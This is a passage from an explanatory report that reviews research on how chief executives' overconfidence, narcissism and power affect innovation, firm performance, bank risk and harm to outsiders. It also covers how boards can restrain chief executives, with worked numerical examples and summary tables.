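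Alberto Galasso and Timothy Simcoe (2011) came closer to comparing a company with itself. They followed 290 large US companies and 627 chief executives from 1980 to 1994, using the option measure of overconfidence. They counted patents but gave more weight to those that later patents cited often, since citations are a rough sign of importance. When an overconfident chief executive took over, a company's weighted count rose by 25 to 35 per cent.

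Galasso and Simcoe explain this with a model in which chief executives innovate to show their ability. Innovation can reveal great ability, but failure damages the chief executive's reputation. An overconfident chief executive underestimates the chance of failure, so is more willing to try. The model predicts a larger effect in competitive industries, and their data supported this. They also found signs that overconfident chief executives were more likely to take a company in a new technological direction. Tang's team similarly found unusual strategies among dominant chief executives in the computer industry.

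The same willingness to ignore doubts can ruin a product. Steve Jobs insisted that the Apple III have no fan or air vents, to keep it quiet, and the computer overheated badly enough to loosen the connections between its chips. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) gives this as an example of how an overconfident chief executive can be a successful innovator and still have costly failures.

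Overconfidence helps where excessive caution is the main problem, and hurts where the projects on offer are mostly bad. Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $60 million. It is worth $20 million on average, but a chief executive afraid of losing their job may reject it. An overconfident one who puts the chance of success at 65 per cent will see an average gain of $44 million and accept. If the possible loss is $120 million instead, the project loses $10 million on average, but the overconfident chief executive will see an average gain of $23 million and still accept. Hirshleifer and his co-authors make a related point about acquisitions, where chief executives may overestimate how well they can control a business they do not know.

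A board's expertise and power may determine which of an overconfident chief executive's projects survive. *When do firms benefit from overconfident CEOs?* (Kraft, Dickler and Withers, 2023) found that overconfident chief executives were most strongly associated with breakthrough inventions when directors had both expertise and power. Companies with overconfident chief executives produced fewer breakthroughs when the board had power but lacked expertise than when it had little of either.

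### Narcissism and fluctuating results

Overconfidence is clearly linked to volatile share prices, but the best-known study of extreme company results concerns narcissism. The 2007 study, by Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick, covered 111 chief executives of US computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. It measured narcissism by how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often company press releases named them, how often they said "I", "me" or "my" in interviews, and how far their pay exceeded that of the second-highest-paid executive.

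Companies with more narcissistic chief executives changed strategy more, and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results were more extreme and fluctuated more from year to year, but were neither better nor worse on average than those of other companies. Adams and her co-authors likewise found that companies with powerful chief executives had more varied results without a worse average. Chatterjee and Hambrick propose a different cause, arguing that narcissistic people favour bold and visible actions because these attract the attention they need.

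Like the study by Tang's team, this one covers computer companies during the technology boom and the crash, so its results may not hold in calmer times. It uses the pay gap as a sign of narcissism, but the gap may reflect power. The size of the photograph may too, since a chief executive who controls the company can choose it. The number of times a chief executive says "I" is less open to this objection, though one who makes all the decisions has some reason to say it.

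### Are founders more overconfident?

Founders appear to be more overconfident than hired chief executives. In 2017, Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared the two groups at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small listed US companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in conference calls about their companies' results. They were also more likely to issue profit forecasts that proved too high, and the way they exercised their stock options suggested they thought their companies were undervalued. Investors did not seem to allow for this overconfidence.

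The finding is more credible because different measures agree. Enthusiastic language might only be salesmanship, but missing a forecast is embarrassing, and leaving an option unexercised puts the founder's own money at risk. Option exercise is probably the least useful of these measures for the most powerful founders. Many of them already own so many shares that they need no options, and they may keep their shares for the votes, whatever they think the shares are worth.

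Founders could be overconfident about their businesses even if they were no more overconfident by temperament than anyone else. Suppose many people consider starting similar businesses that would earn only an ordinary return. Each person estimates the extra return with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Only the 16 per cent whose estimates are above 10 points go ahead, and on average they expect about 15 points more than they will get. Hired chief executives are not selected in the same way, because they also have to convince a board.

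Founders whose hopes were badly wrong mostly lose their companies, so the founders of large listed companies have seen their optimism proved justified at least once. That success could teach them to judge opportunities better, but researchers think it also contributes to hubris. According to Miao's team, earlier research suggests that overconfident entrepreneurs may raise too little capital, make overly optimistic forecasts and remain unaware of poor performance.

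Overconfidence could therefore account for part of the founder effect in Adams's study. Neither study shows how large that part is, because Adams's team did not measure confidence, and Lee and his co-authors did not separate the effect of confidence from that of founders' power.

### What the combined studies show

Individual studies use different samples and measures, so researchers have pooled them in meta-analyses. Miao and colleagues combined 50 samples totaling 269,512 observations. The average correlation between a chief executive's overconfidence and the company's performance was 0.10, or 0.13 after adjusting for likely errors in measuring both.

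| Samples | Number | Average adjusted correlation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.17) |
| Malmendier and Tate's measure of overconfidence | 20 | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.13) |
| Adapted versions of that measure | 20 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.20) |
| Other measures of overconfidence | 10 | 0.18 (0.06 to 0.31) |
| Performance measured by profitability | 40 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.19) |
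| Performance measured by growth | 10 | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) |
| Performance measured by market value or share returns | 10 | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.18) |

A correlation of 0.13 is small, since it means that overconfidence accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variance in performance. Miao and colleagues present the unadjusted figure of 0.10 more favourably. If half of all companies succeed and half of chief executives are overconfident, 55 per cent of the overconfident ones would lead successful companies, compared with 45 per cent of the others. They also point out that most of what researchers can measure about a company's leadership is even more weakly linked to performance. In another meta-analysis, the correlation between performance and having one person as both chief executive and chair was 0.010.

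The correlation varies a lot around the average. Miao's team estimate that 80 per cent of the true correlations in different settings lie between −0.07 and 0.32. If they follow a bell curve, about one in five is negative. Some of the variation may be between countries. The correlation was 0.15 in countries whose cultures score high on assertiveness and 0.05 in the rest, and the researchers found similar gaps on seven other cultural dimensions. But the eight comparisons aren't independent. For three of the dimensions, the samples fall into groups of exactly the same size with the same results, which suggests that the researchers compared the same countries three times. Differences in stock markets, company law or how local researchers measure overconfidence could also produce these gaps.

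*Governance beyond borders* (Agarwal, Edacherian and colleagues, 2025) combined 116 effect sizes from around the world and found that the link between executives' overconfidence and performance depended on a country's governance, the effectiveness of its boards and its protection of shareholders. A single worldwide average is therefore a poor guide to what an overconfident executive will do at a particular company.

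*Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), the largest of these meta-analyses, covers 199 studies and again found that overconfidence was, on average, good for performance. The paper proposed that overconfident chief executives take more strategic risks and that these risks tend to improve performance. The data supported this as a partial explanation. The link was generally stronger where managers had more discretion.

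Miao and colleagues tested a similar explanation based on entrepreneurial orientation, a company's tendency to innovate, act ahead of its competitors and take risks. Overconfidence had a link of 0.20 with this tendency, which had a link of 0.27 with performance. Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of 0.05, less than half of the overall link of 0.13 between overconfidence and performance. The results therefore do not support their conclusion that entrepreneurial orientation fully explains why overconfident chief executives' companies do better. They left out any direct link because a model without one fitted the data well and adding one barely improved the fit. But their fit statistics imply an effective sample of only about 430, too few to reliably detect the remaining link of about 0.08. Risk-taking is more likely to be a partial explanation, as the larger meta-analysis found.

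Evidence on technology companies is scarce. Only two of the 50 samples in Miao's analysis came specifically from high-technology industries, and their average correlation was 0.03. Four samples from low-technology industries averaged 0.18. Neither average was distinguishable from zero. The difference between the groups was not significant either, but with so few samples the analysis could have missed a large one.

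None of these correlations shows that overconfidence improves performance. Success can make people confident, and it leads journalists to describe them as confident. Some measures also treat chief executives as overconfident if they keep valuable options, and success makes options more valuable. This last problem should affect Malmendier and Tate's own measure most, but that measure had the lowest correlation, so the problem cannot explain the whole result. The measures with higher correlations may still reflect past success in other ways. Standard tests showed no sign that journals had favoured positive results, but they cannot detect a bias that all the studies share.

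### Better on average, with worse disasters

Even if overconfidence raises average performance, it can make the worst results more common. Suppose companies with realistic chief executives earn 8 per cent on their assets on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and companies with overconfident ones earn 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12. If the groups are equally large, the correlation between overconfidence and performance is about 0.09, close to the unadjusted figure Miao's team found. The increase in spread is an assumption, similar in size to the founder effect in Adams's study. The table gives each group's chance of a bad year if results follow a bell curve.

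| Result | Realistic chief executive | Overconfident chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| A loss of more than 12% of assets | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| A loss of more than 22% of assets | 0.14% | 0.38% |

The companies with overconfident chief executives make losses slightly less often, but they make very large losses more often. The ratio between the groups grows with the size of the loss, from about one and a half at 12 per cent of assets to nearly three at 22 per cent. Far from the centre, the wider spread of their results increasingly outweighs their two-point advantage in the average.

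A meta-analysis of average performance cannot detect this difference, because a correlation with performance measures whether one group tends to do better than the other, not how much results vary within each group. The pooled samples may also miss some of the worst outcomes, since researchers who need several years of accounts leave out companies that collapse early. If overconfident chief executives lead more of those companies, the published average is too high.

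A diversified shareholder would still prefer the overconfident chief executives in this example, because the average already includes the rare collapses, but an employee whose pension is in one company's shares would have good reason to prefer a realistic chief executive.

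## Does a chief executive's power lead to harm outside the firm?

There is little direct evidence on whether powerful chief executives cause more harm to outsiders, and the studies that exist disagree. Most researchers measure risk by share prices and profits, which reflect what shareholders gain and lose. Fewer have studied outcomes that also affect other people, such as bank failures, risky mortgages, waste and misconduct. None of these is the same as an accident that injures people who had no part in the company's decisions. Several of the studies are also about overconfident chief executives, who may not be powerful.

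Banks provide the most useful evidence because other people pay for part of their losses. When a bank fails, large depositors may lose money, a public insurance fund may have to repay the other depositors, and businesses that relied on the bank for loans may struggle to replace them.

### Why shareholders may want more risk than society does

A bank's shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but no more. Suppose a bank has $8 million from its shareholders and $92 million from depositors, and lends all $100 million. It can make safe loans, which will be worth $102 million in a year, or risky loans, which have an even chance of being worth $120 million or $80 million. The table ignores interest on deposits and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

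| | Safe loans | Risky loans, good year | Risky loans, bad year | Risky loans, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the loans | 102 | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Shareholders' part | 10 | 28 | 0 | 14 |
| Left for depositors | 92 | 92 | 80 | 86 |

The risky loans are worth $2 million less on average, but the shareholders expect to be $4 million better off with them, because somebody else bears a $12 million loss in a bad year. Without deposit insurance, depositors would bear that loss, so they would have good reason to demand higher interest or move their money. When deposits are insured, a public fund makes up the loss, so most depositors don't need to care how the bank lends. The fund can charge risky banks more, but only if it recognises the risk in time.

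The shareholders' preference depends on how much of their own money is at stake. If they had put in $30 million and the depositors $70 million, the shareholders would get $32 million from the safe loans and an average of $30 million from the risky ones, so they would choose the safe loans.

Owners of other companies face a similar incentive if their company can cause more damage than it is worth. If a chemical company worth $1 billion has an accident that does $10 billion of damage, its shareholders lose at most $1 billion.

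If powerful chief executives avoid risk to protect their jobs, as agency theory predicts, they may choose safer loans than shareholders want, which would also protect depositors and taxpayers.

### Powerful chief executives at banks

This may explain the findings of Pathan (2009), *Strong boards, CEO power and bank risk-taking*, which studied 212 large US bank holding companies between 1997 and 2004. Banks took less risk if the chief executive could control the board's decisions, and more risk if they had a strong board, which Pathan defined as one that reflected shareholders' interests. This was particularly true of small boards. A board that serves shareholders faithfully may therefore make a bank more dangerous to everyone else.

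Pathan's data end before the financial crisis, so they may miss the risks that mattered most to outsiders. A bank that lends to people who can barely afford their mortgages can report steady profits as long as house prices rise, because borrowers in trouble can sell or refinance. Its shares might look safer than those of a more careful bank until the year it fails.

A later study, *The effect of CEO power on bank risk* (2019), found that US banks with both a powerful chief executive and a relatively poor balance sheet were more likely to take risks. This fits the example above, in which shareholders with little money left in the bank prefer the risky loans. The chief executive of a weak bank may prefer them too, since a successful gamble may be the only way to keep the job. The study also found some evidence that institutional investors, such as pension funds, reinforced powerful chief executives'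 preference for risk. However, a poor balance sheet can result from earlier gambles, so it is hard to tell whether weakness led to risk-taking or the reverse.

Mortgage lending before the financial crisis is a clearer example of a decision that later hurt outsiders. US subprime lending, which is mortgage lending to borrowers with poor credit, grew from $65 billion in 1997 to $665 billion in 2005. *CEO Power and Risk Taking* (Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle, 2012) compared financial firms that specialised in subprime loans with similar firms that did not, using 74 firms in matched pairs and 344 firm-years of data from 1997 to 2005. It reports "general support" for the hypothesis that power makes chief executives more likely to take excessive risks.

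Lewellyn and Muller-Kahle point out that the losses from subprime lending reached homeowners, their communities and depositors. But they studied the decision to specialise in these loans, not the losses, so the link to harm depends on what happened to the industry as a whole. The harm was not purely accidental either. They quote the general counsel of WMC Mortgage, a major subprime lender, who said that everyone in the industry knew there was risk.

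The matched pairs also make it hard to judge how much power matters, because the researchers chose half of the firms for being subprime lenders. Suppose that 60 per cent of subprime specialists and 40 per cent of other lenders have powerful chief executives, and that 5 per cent of all lenders are specialists. About 7 per cent of lenders with powerful chief executives would then specialise in subprime loans, compared with about 3 per cent of the rest. The first share is roughly double the second, but more than nine in ten lenders with powerful chief executives would still not be specialists. Power may not be the cause of the difference, since a lender that grew quickly by selling subprime loans could have rewarded its chief executive with more control.

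In Europe, powerful chief executives seem to have made bank mergers safer. Sghaier and Hamza (2024), in *CEO power and risk taking*, examined 214 deals by buyers in the European Union between 2010 and 2022, and compared the change in each buyer's risk with that at similar banks. Risk fell more, or rose less, if the chief executive also chaired the board, owned many shares, had high pay or had long experience, but it increased at banks whose chief executives had more prestige. Gong's team found similar caution in acquisitions outside the financial sector. The study is some evidence against the idea that power always endangers depositors, though it covers only banks that made acquisitions, in a period when regulators were watching banks closely after the crisis.

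*Do Powerful CEOs determine Microfinance Performance?* (Galema, Lensink and Mersland, 2012) studied 280 microfinance institutions, which make small loans to poor people. Some were companies and others were non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The paper concluded that powerful chief executives had more freedom in the NGOs and used it to make more extreme decisions, which increased risk. Shareholders' appetite for risk cannot explain this result, because NGOs have no shareholders. NGOs with powerful chief executives also performed worse. The averaging argument predicts more extreme decisions where chief executives have wide discretion, but it does not predict worse average performance, which Adams and her co-authors did not find at large US companies.

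Galema and his co-authors wrote after a 2010 crisis in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, which followed suicides that they link to microfinance. A charitable purpose evidently does not remove the risk of one-person control. But their study measures risk to the lenders, not how borrowers fared, so it does not establish that such control harmed borrowers.

### Overconfident bank chief executives in the crisis

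Research on overconfidence provides the clearest link between a chief executive's character and bank failures. *CEO overconfidence and financial crisis* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied listed US banks from 1994 to 2009, a period that included the Russian crisis of 1998 and the worldwide crisis of 2007 to 2009. It classed chief executives as overconfident if they were reluctant to exercise valuable stock options. The figures below come from a summary that one of the researchers published under the same title (Lin, 2016).

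| | Overconfident chief executive | Other chief executives |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in loans, ordinary years | 15.0% | 10.4% |
| Yearly growth in real estate loans, ordinary years | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| Chief executive replaced, crisis years | 25.9% | 15.8% |
| Bank failed, crisis years | 10.4% | 4.2% |

Banks with overconfident chief executives also increased their borrowing faster in ordinary years. When a crisis came, more of their loans went bad, and the losses did more damage because the banks had borrowed so much. Some depositors withdrew their money, and banks had to sell assets at low prices, which reduced the assets' value further.

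Bank failure is the closest of these outcomes to accidental harm to the public, because nobody intends it and other people bear part of the loss. The difference in failure rates rests on few cases, though. The percentages match 14 failures in 135 cases and 5 in 120, and if those are the numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 6 per cent of the time. The overall finding is more convincing than this one comparison because the results for lending, defaults and profits all support it.

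The chief executives may not have been the original cause. Banks that had an overconfident chief executive in 1997 were still likely to have one before the crisis of 2007, even though such banks had lost heavily in 1998. Lin takes this as a sign that some banks have an aggressive culture and hire people who suit it. If so, replacing the chief executive would achieve little unless the board also changed what it looked for in candidates.

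Silipo, Verga and Hlebik (2017) reached a different conclusion about which banks took the most risk. They measured US banks' confidence by how much each bank set aside for bad loans, reasoning that a confident bank expects fewer losses. Banks with middling confidence, rather than the most confident ones, increased their risk-taking, lending and leverage fastest before 2007 and lost the most in the crash. The two measures may capture different things, since a bank's accounts reflect the views of many people and a chief executive's option holdings reflect one person's. But the disagreement is a reason not to treat the link between overconfidence and the crisis as settled.

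Overconfident chief executives seem to influence bank lending more when they are powerful. *Déjà Vu*, a study of mortgage lending after the crisis, found that banks with overconfident chief executives were more likely to approve risky borrowers. The difference was larger if the chief executive was powerful or governance was weak. Hayward and Hambrick found a similar pattern for hubris and acquisition premiums. Tighter regulation after the crisis reduced the difference in lending but did not remove it. Approving risky borrowers does not necessarily cause harm, because many of them repay and would otherwise not have been able to buy a home.

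### Banks that fall together

The failure of a single bank does limited damage if healthy banks can take over its customers, but if many banks are in trouble at once, none can step in, and lending to the whole economy shrinks. Regulators call this danger systemic risk. *CEO overconfidence and bank systemic risk* (Liu, Le and Thompson, 2020) tested whether overconfident chief executives add to it, using data on 164 US bank holding companies from 1994 to 2014.

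Their main measure was a bank's average share price fall on the stock market's worst 5 per cent of days each year. The average fall was 2.2 per cent at banks whose chief executives were not overconfident, and 0.3 percentage points (13.6 per cent) larger under an overconfident one. The researchers allowed for lasting differences between banks, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects aggressive banks hiring aggressive people. They acknowledge that a bank could still have changed its strategy and its chief executive at the same time, and tried to address this with further tests.

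Liu and colleagues conclude that overconfident chief executives can impose costs on people outside the bank. Their measure is a closer proxy for those costs than ordinary volatility, but it still measures shareholders' losses. If the market falls by 2 per cent on a typical bad day, a rise in a bank's *β* from 1.1 to 1.25 would produce the same difference of 0.3 percentage points, whether or not the bank's troubles spread to anyone else.

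They also found that banks with overconfident chief executives held 66 per cent more private mortgage-backed securities, which are bundles of mortgages without a government-sponsored guarantee. These securities tied many banks to the same housing market. The increase was small relative to a bank's total assets, from 1.1 to about 1.8 per cent. If shareholders fund 9 per cent of a bank's assets, roughly the average here, losing the entire additional holding would cost them about a twelfth of their money.

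The evidence from the crisis is weaker. Among 108 banks, those with overconfident chief executives lost an average of 37.7 per cent of their market value between July 2007 and December 2008, and the others lost 34.9 per cent. Individual losses ranged from 18 per cent at US Bancorp to 86 per cent at Citigroup. If their standard deviation was about 30 percentage points, a gap of 2.8 points between groups of 40 and 68 banks could easily be due to chance. When the researchers instead judged overconfidence by the language of annual reports, the overconfident group had a larger average loss but a smaller median loss.

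### Irresponsible conduct and waste

Outside banking, researchers have studied a much broader range of harm. They use "corporate social irresponsibility" to mean conduct that hurts groups such as employees, customers and local communities, and "corporate social responsibility" to mean efforts to benefit them. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) pooled 420 studies of how chief executives' traits relate to both.

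Most of the traits examined were linked to responsible conduct, but the links to irresponsible conduct were less consistent. Companies with more narcissistic chief executives had more of both kinds of conduct. The taste for attention that Chatterjee and Hambrick describe could lead to a large donation as well as a reckless expansion. Both kinds were less common at companies whose chief executives had served for a long time. Many researchers use tenure to measure power, so this is weak evidence against the idea that power leads to harm. However, boards may also keep chief executives because they have avoided scandals.

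The meta-analysis also found a moderate positive correlation between responsible and irresponsible conduct. Company size may explain this, since larger companies have more money for good causes and more operations that can go wrong. Whatever the reason, a company's charitable record is a poor guide to whether it is safe.

Because the analysis pools many studies, its findings are unlikely to depend on one unusual sample. But those studies are mostly correlational, and irresponsibility is a very broad category. It includes deliberate acts, such as underpaying staff, and accidents, such as a plant explosion, and a chief executive's traits could affect the two differently.

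The evidence linking power to waste is more direct. *CEO Power and Corporate Environmental Sustainability* (2026) studied listed companies in 37 countries from 2002 to 2019 and found that companies with powerful chief executives produced more waste. The paper suggests that powerful chief executives take more risks and put short-term profit first. The link was stronger where governance was poor and in common-law countries, whose legal systems derive from England's.

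The link between a chief executive's power and waste was also stronger in industries that are not environmentally sensitive. If the same applied to accidents, power would matter least in the industries that can do the most damage, perhaps because regulators and the public watch them closely. But waste is a routine by-product that managers can measure and plan for. The amount produced also does not determine the harm, since a company may recycle its waste or dump it in a river. The study is therefore weak evidence about rare accidents, despite its wide coverage.

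Power can also help a chief executive who wants to reduce environmental damage. Judith Walls and Pascual Berrone examined 267 companies and concluded that how far a company adopts green policies usually depends on its chief executive, according to a summary by the business school IESE. Brahma and Economou cite some studies in which power reduced social responsibility and others in which power increased it. The effect of power may depend on what the chief executive wants, as with the Finnish chief executives' borrowing.

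### Misleading investors

Overconfident chief executives also appear more likely to mislead people about their companies. In a US securities class action, investors sue together over losses they blame on a company's false or incomplete statements. They must show that the company misled the market deliberately or recklessly. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2018) examined these suits from 1996 to 2012. The data covered 1,500 companies and nearly 1,400 suits, according to Stevens Institute of Technology, where Suman Banerjee works.

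Companies with overconfident chief executives were about a third more likely to face a lawsuit in a given year, with a risk of about 6 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent for other companies. Overconfidence among the other senior executives raised the risk further. The researchers found similar results when they left out suits that courts had dismissed, so frivolous claims alone do not explain the difference.

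Banerjee and colleagues suggest that overconfident executives expect to fix a problem before anyone notices, so they delay reporting it. Another possible explanation is that the option measure is biased towards companies whose shares have done well. Those shares have further to fall, and investors sue after a fall. The researchers still found the link after adjusting their measure for share performance, which makes this explanation less likely.

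They also used the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required more independent boards and made chief executives personally certify the accounts. Before the Act, overconfidence raised the risk of a lawsuit at companies that did not yet meet its main requirements, but not at those that already did. Afterwards, the effect of overconfidence fell sharply at the companies that had not met the requirements and hardly changed at the others. A general change in the stock market would probably have affected both groups, so this is better evidence than a comparison of the years before and after the Act.

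Chief executives showed fewer signs of overconfidence after a lawsuit, which the researchers interpret as a change in behaviour. Part of the decline could be automatic, because a fall in the share price leaves a chief executive with fewer valuable stock options to hold on to.

Of these outcomes, class actions are the least like accidental harm to the public, because the victims are investors and the alleged conduct is deliberate or reckless. But a chief executive who hides bad news from investors may also hide it from regulators or customers. If the bad news is a product fault, hiding it could injure people who own no shares, and a lawsuit over the share price would not include them.

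## Can a board restrain a powerful chief executive?

A board can restrain an overconfident chief executive, and the best evidence comes from US companies that had to make their boards more independent after 2002. A powerful chief executive is harder to restrain, because they can influence who the directors are and what they know.

### What a board needs

Directors can advise a chief executive, monitor them or veto their decisions. Advice leaves the decision with the chief executive, so it works only if they listen. Monitoring means checking what the chief executive has done and responding, if necessary by dismissing them. It can deter bad decisions and correct them early, but it comes too late for a mistake that nobody can undo. A veto stops a decision before it takes effect, though boards usually reserve it for a few large commitments, such as mergers.

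Directors need information for all three, and most of it comes from the chief executive. Brahma and Economou cite research arguing that a chief executive who also chairs the board can use this information advantage to keep directors from making informed decisions. An overconfident chief executive may also have less information to give them. *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents a theoretical model in which overconfident chief executives invest too little in gathering information.

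Directors also need independence, because those who owe their seats or their income to the chief executive risk losing them if they object. They need enough expertise to tell a good plan from a bad one. Finally, they need a credible power to dismiss the chief executive. In Goel and Thakor's model, the board dismisses chief executives who are much too timid or much too confident. Real directors can do this only if the chief executive cannot remove them first. The founder in the earlier example, with 10 per cent of the shares and 53 per cent of the votes, could replace the whole board.

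A veto is of little use without information, as the earlier screening example shows. In that example, half of 100 proposals are sound and each sound project earns $1 million. An informed board judges projects as well as the chief executive does and errs independently. An uninformed board rejects at random 40 per cent of the projects the chief executive approves.

| Board | Sound projects passed | Unsound projects passed | Profit if each unsound project loses $1m | Profit if each unsound project loses $5m |
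|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80% | 30% | $25.0m | −$35.0m |
| Informed, with a veto | 64% | 9% | $27.5m | $9.5m |
| Uninformed, with a veto | 48% | 18% | $15.0m | −$21.0m |

An uninformed board with a veto does more damage than one that approves everything if mistakes lose the company little money. When mistakes lose it a lot, even random vetoes save money, but only because the company does less, and it would do better still to launch nothing.

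### Boards after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and new stock exchange rules required most listed US companies to have a majority of independent directors and a fully independent audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, used these changes as a natural experiment. They found that overconfident chief executives invested less and took less risk after the changes, while their companies became more profitable and more valuable.

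The researchers gave details in a draft, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014), whose figures may differ from the published ones. It covers about 22,000 company-years between 1992 and 2012. For each chief executive, they divided the gain available on each exercisable option by the share price. An option to buy at $50 when the shares trade at $80 would score 30/80, or 0.375, and the average score was 0.31. They then estimated how the link between this score and investment changed:

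investment = *a* + *b*₁ × confidence + *b*₂ × confidence × after + other traits

"After" equals one from 2002 onwards and zero before. The link between confidence and investment is therefore *b*₁ before the Act and *b*₁ + *b*₂ after it. This difference-in-differences design compares the change under confident chief executives with the change under others, so a recession that affects both groups equally does not distort the result.

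For capital spending relative to assets, *b*₁ was 1.88 and *b*₂ was −1.40, so about three quarters of the extra spending disappeared. Comparing each company with itself over time gives a reduction of just under two thirds. The link between confidence and Tobin's Q also strengthened, from 0.09, barely distinguishable from zero, to 0.24, which suggests the lost investment had mostly been wasteful. *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance* (Ross 2016), a summary for investors, says that overconfidence itself declined. But the draft describes overconfidence as fairly stable over time, so boards seem to have limited what overconfident chief executives could do without changing what they believed.

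The effect on risk was smaller and was mainly on systematic risk. At companies whose chief executives were in the most confident quarter, *β* fell by 0.11 relative to other companies. The variance of firm-specific returns fell by only about 4 per cent, so idiosyncratic volatility fell by about 2 per cent. For the share in the earlier example, with a *β* of 1.2, the two changes together would reduce total volatility from 30 per cent to about 28.7 per cent.

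Technology shares had crashed shortly before 2002, and many confident chief executives had presumably been spending heavily in the boom. To check whether this explained the results, the researchers looked separately at companies that had met the new requirements in every year from 1998 to 2001. The Act should have changed little at these companies, and the researchers found no significant change in their investment, profits or value. They also found none of these changes under chief executives in the least confident quarter.

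These comparisons make it more likely that the reforms caused the fall in investment. They are less convincing for risk, because idiosyncratic risk also fell at companies that already complied, so something other than the new rules may have reduced it. The comparison also has less statistical power than the main analysis, because only about 7,500 company-years, a third of the full sample, had the necessary data on boards. It could therefore have missed an effect that was clear in the full sample.

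Gong's team used the same Act and found tentative signs that, at companies with powerful chief executives, share prices began to move more after acquisitions. The two results are compatible. If overconfident chief executives tend to be bold and powerful ones cautious, a stronger board would limit both tendencies.

### How the chair can steer a discussion

Formal independence does not determine what directors talk about. Christopher Tuggle and colleagues studied transcripts of board meetings, which researchers rarely see. *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the transcripts came from 88 listed US companies with 197 chief executives and covered 1994 to 2015. The researchers used text-analysis software to measure whether directors discussed risk-taking in positive or negative terms, and judged chief executives' narcissism by much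 the same signs as Chatterjee and Hambrick, including relative pay.

Boards with more narcissistic chief executives discussed risk-taking more positively, and the more positive boards committed more money to it. The link between narcissism and positive discussion was stronger when the chief executive also chaired the board. A chair sets the agenda and decides who speaks. In a 2024 summary of the study, the Strategic Management Society adds that a chair can invite outside experts who favour a plan and choose a pleasant place to meet.

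A board can vote freely and still provide little restraint if its directors hear mainly the case in favour of a project. Their errors will then resemble the chief executive's, and requiring their approval will stop few bad projects. Hayward and Hambrick found that hubris went with higher acquisition premiums where boards were weak, which may partly reflect the same process.

However, directors may speak warmly about a risky plan because it is a good one, in which case their tone would not cause the spending. Relative pay may reflect the chief executive's power over the board rather than narcissism. The 88 companies came from a pool of more than 1,900, and companies whose transcripts researchers can analyse may not be typical.

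### Directors who know the business

Directors who understand new technology can make better use of an overconfident chief executive. As noted earlier, Kraft and colleagues found that such chief executives were most strongly associated with breakthrough inventions where the board had both expertise and power. *Overconfident CEOs are at their best alongside experienced board members* (Anderer, 2024) reports that, with such a board, breakthroughs increased by 113 per cent of the sample average. If the average company produced one breakthrough a year, that would mean about 1.1 more.

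Expertise here meant previous experience with breakthrough innovation, and power meant independence from the chief executive. Directors could be independent because, for example, someone else chaired the board, or they had served longer than the chief executive or owned a significant stake. Priscilla Kraft explains that the aim is to guide these chief executives towards better projects without stopping them from innovating. Powerful directors can insist on evidence before they commit money and ask for changes when a project goes badly. Experienced directors know which evidence to ask for, and are less likely to reject a project just because it might fail.

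The result is consistent with the finding by Tang's team that powerful boards improved dominant chief executives' odds of a big win. It also helps explain why power alone is not enough. Powerful boards without expertise were associated with fewer breakthroughs, as we would expect from the table if an uninformed board has a veto and mistakes do little harm. But successful inventors may also attract experienced directors, so the board may not have caused the whole difference. The study also counted inventions, not failures or accidents, and a board that is good at picking promising technologies may not be good at recognising dangerous ones.

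### How power weakens the board

A chief executive who can influence board appointments may face less opposition from the board. *Who Shall Govern?* (Westphal and Zajac, 1995) studied 413 of the largest US companies from 1986 to 1991. New directors tended to resemble demographically whichever was more powerful, the chief executive or the existing board. Greater similarity between the chief executive and the board was followed by more generous pay for the chief executive, which suggests that similar directors were more sympathetic.

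In the averaging model, such appointments raise *r*, the correlation between people's errors, so a larger board adds few new opinions. But Westphal and Zajac measured pay, not risk, and Adams's team found no direct link between the chief executive's role in choosing directors and the variability of results.

Keeping the chief executive out of the formal process for choosing directors should help a board act as a restraint. Shivdasani and Yermack's *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* found that companies appointed fewer independent directors, and more outsiders with conflicts of interest, when the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or there was no such committee. Investors also reacted less favourably when these companies appointed independent directors.

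US rules now keep chief executives off nominating committees, but they still have informal influence. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) cites interviews in which 73 per cent of directors said that chief executives influenced the choice of audit committee members. The paper's own study covers 21,039 US company-years from 2006 to 2017. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of chief executive power reduced the probability that a company appointed an accounting expert to its audit committee by 23 per cent, or about three percentage points from an average of 13 per cent.

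Bedford and her co-authors found little sign that accounting experts avoid powerful chief executives, rather than being avoided by them. Experts were no more likely to leave companies with powerful chief executives, and they were not paid more to serve there. The chief executive's social ties to the nominating committee were an important part of the pattern, which suggests personal influence.

Outsiders usually cannot see who proposed a director. A US rule introduced in 2003 requires companies to disclose this, but Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023), in *Searching For Directors*, found the information missing for 74 per cent of new independent directors. Where companies did disclose it, the chief executive or another executive had recommended 20 per cent of the directors. A company has more reason to omit the information when an executive made the recommendation, so the true share may be higher.

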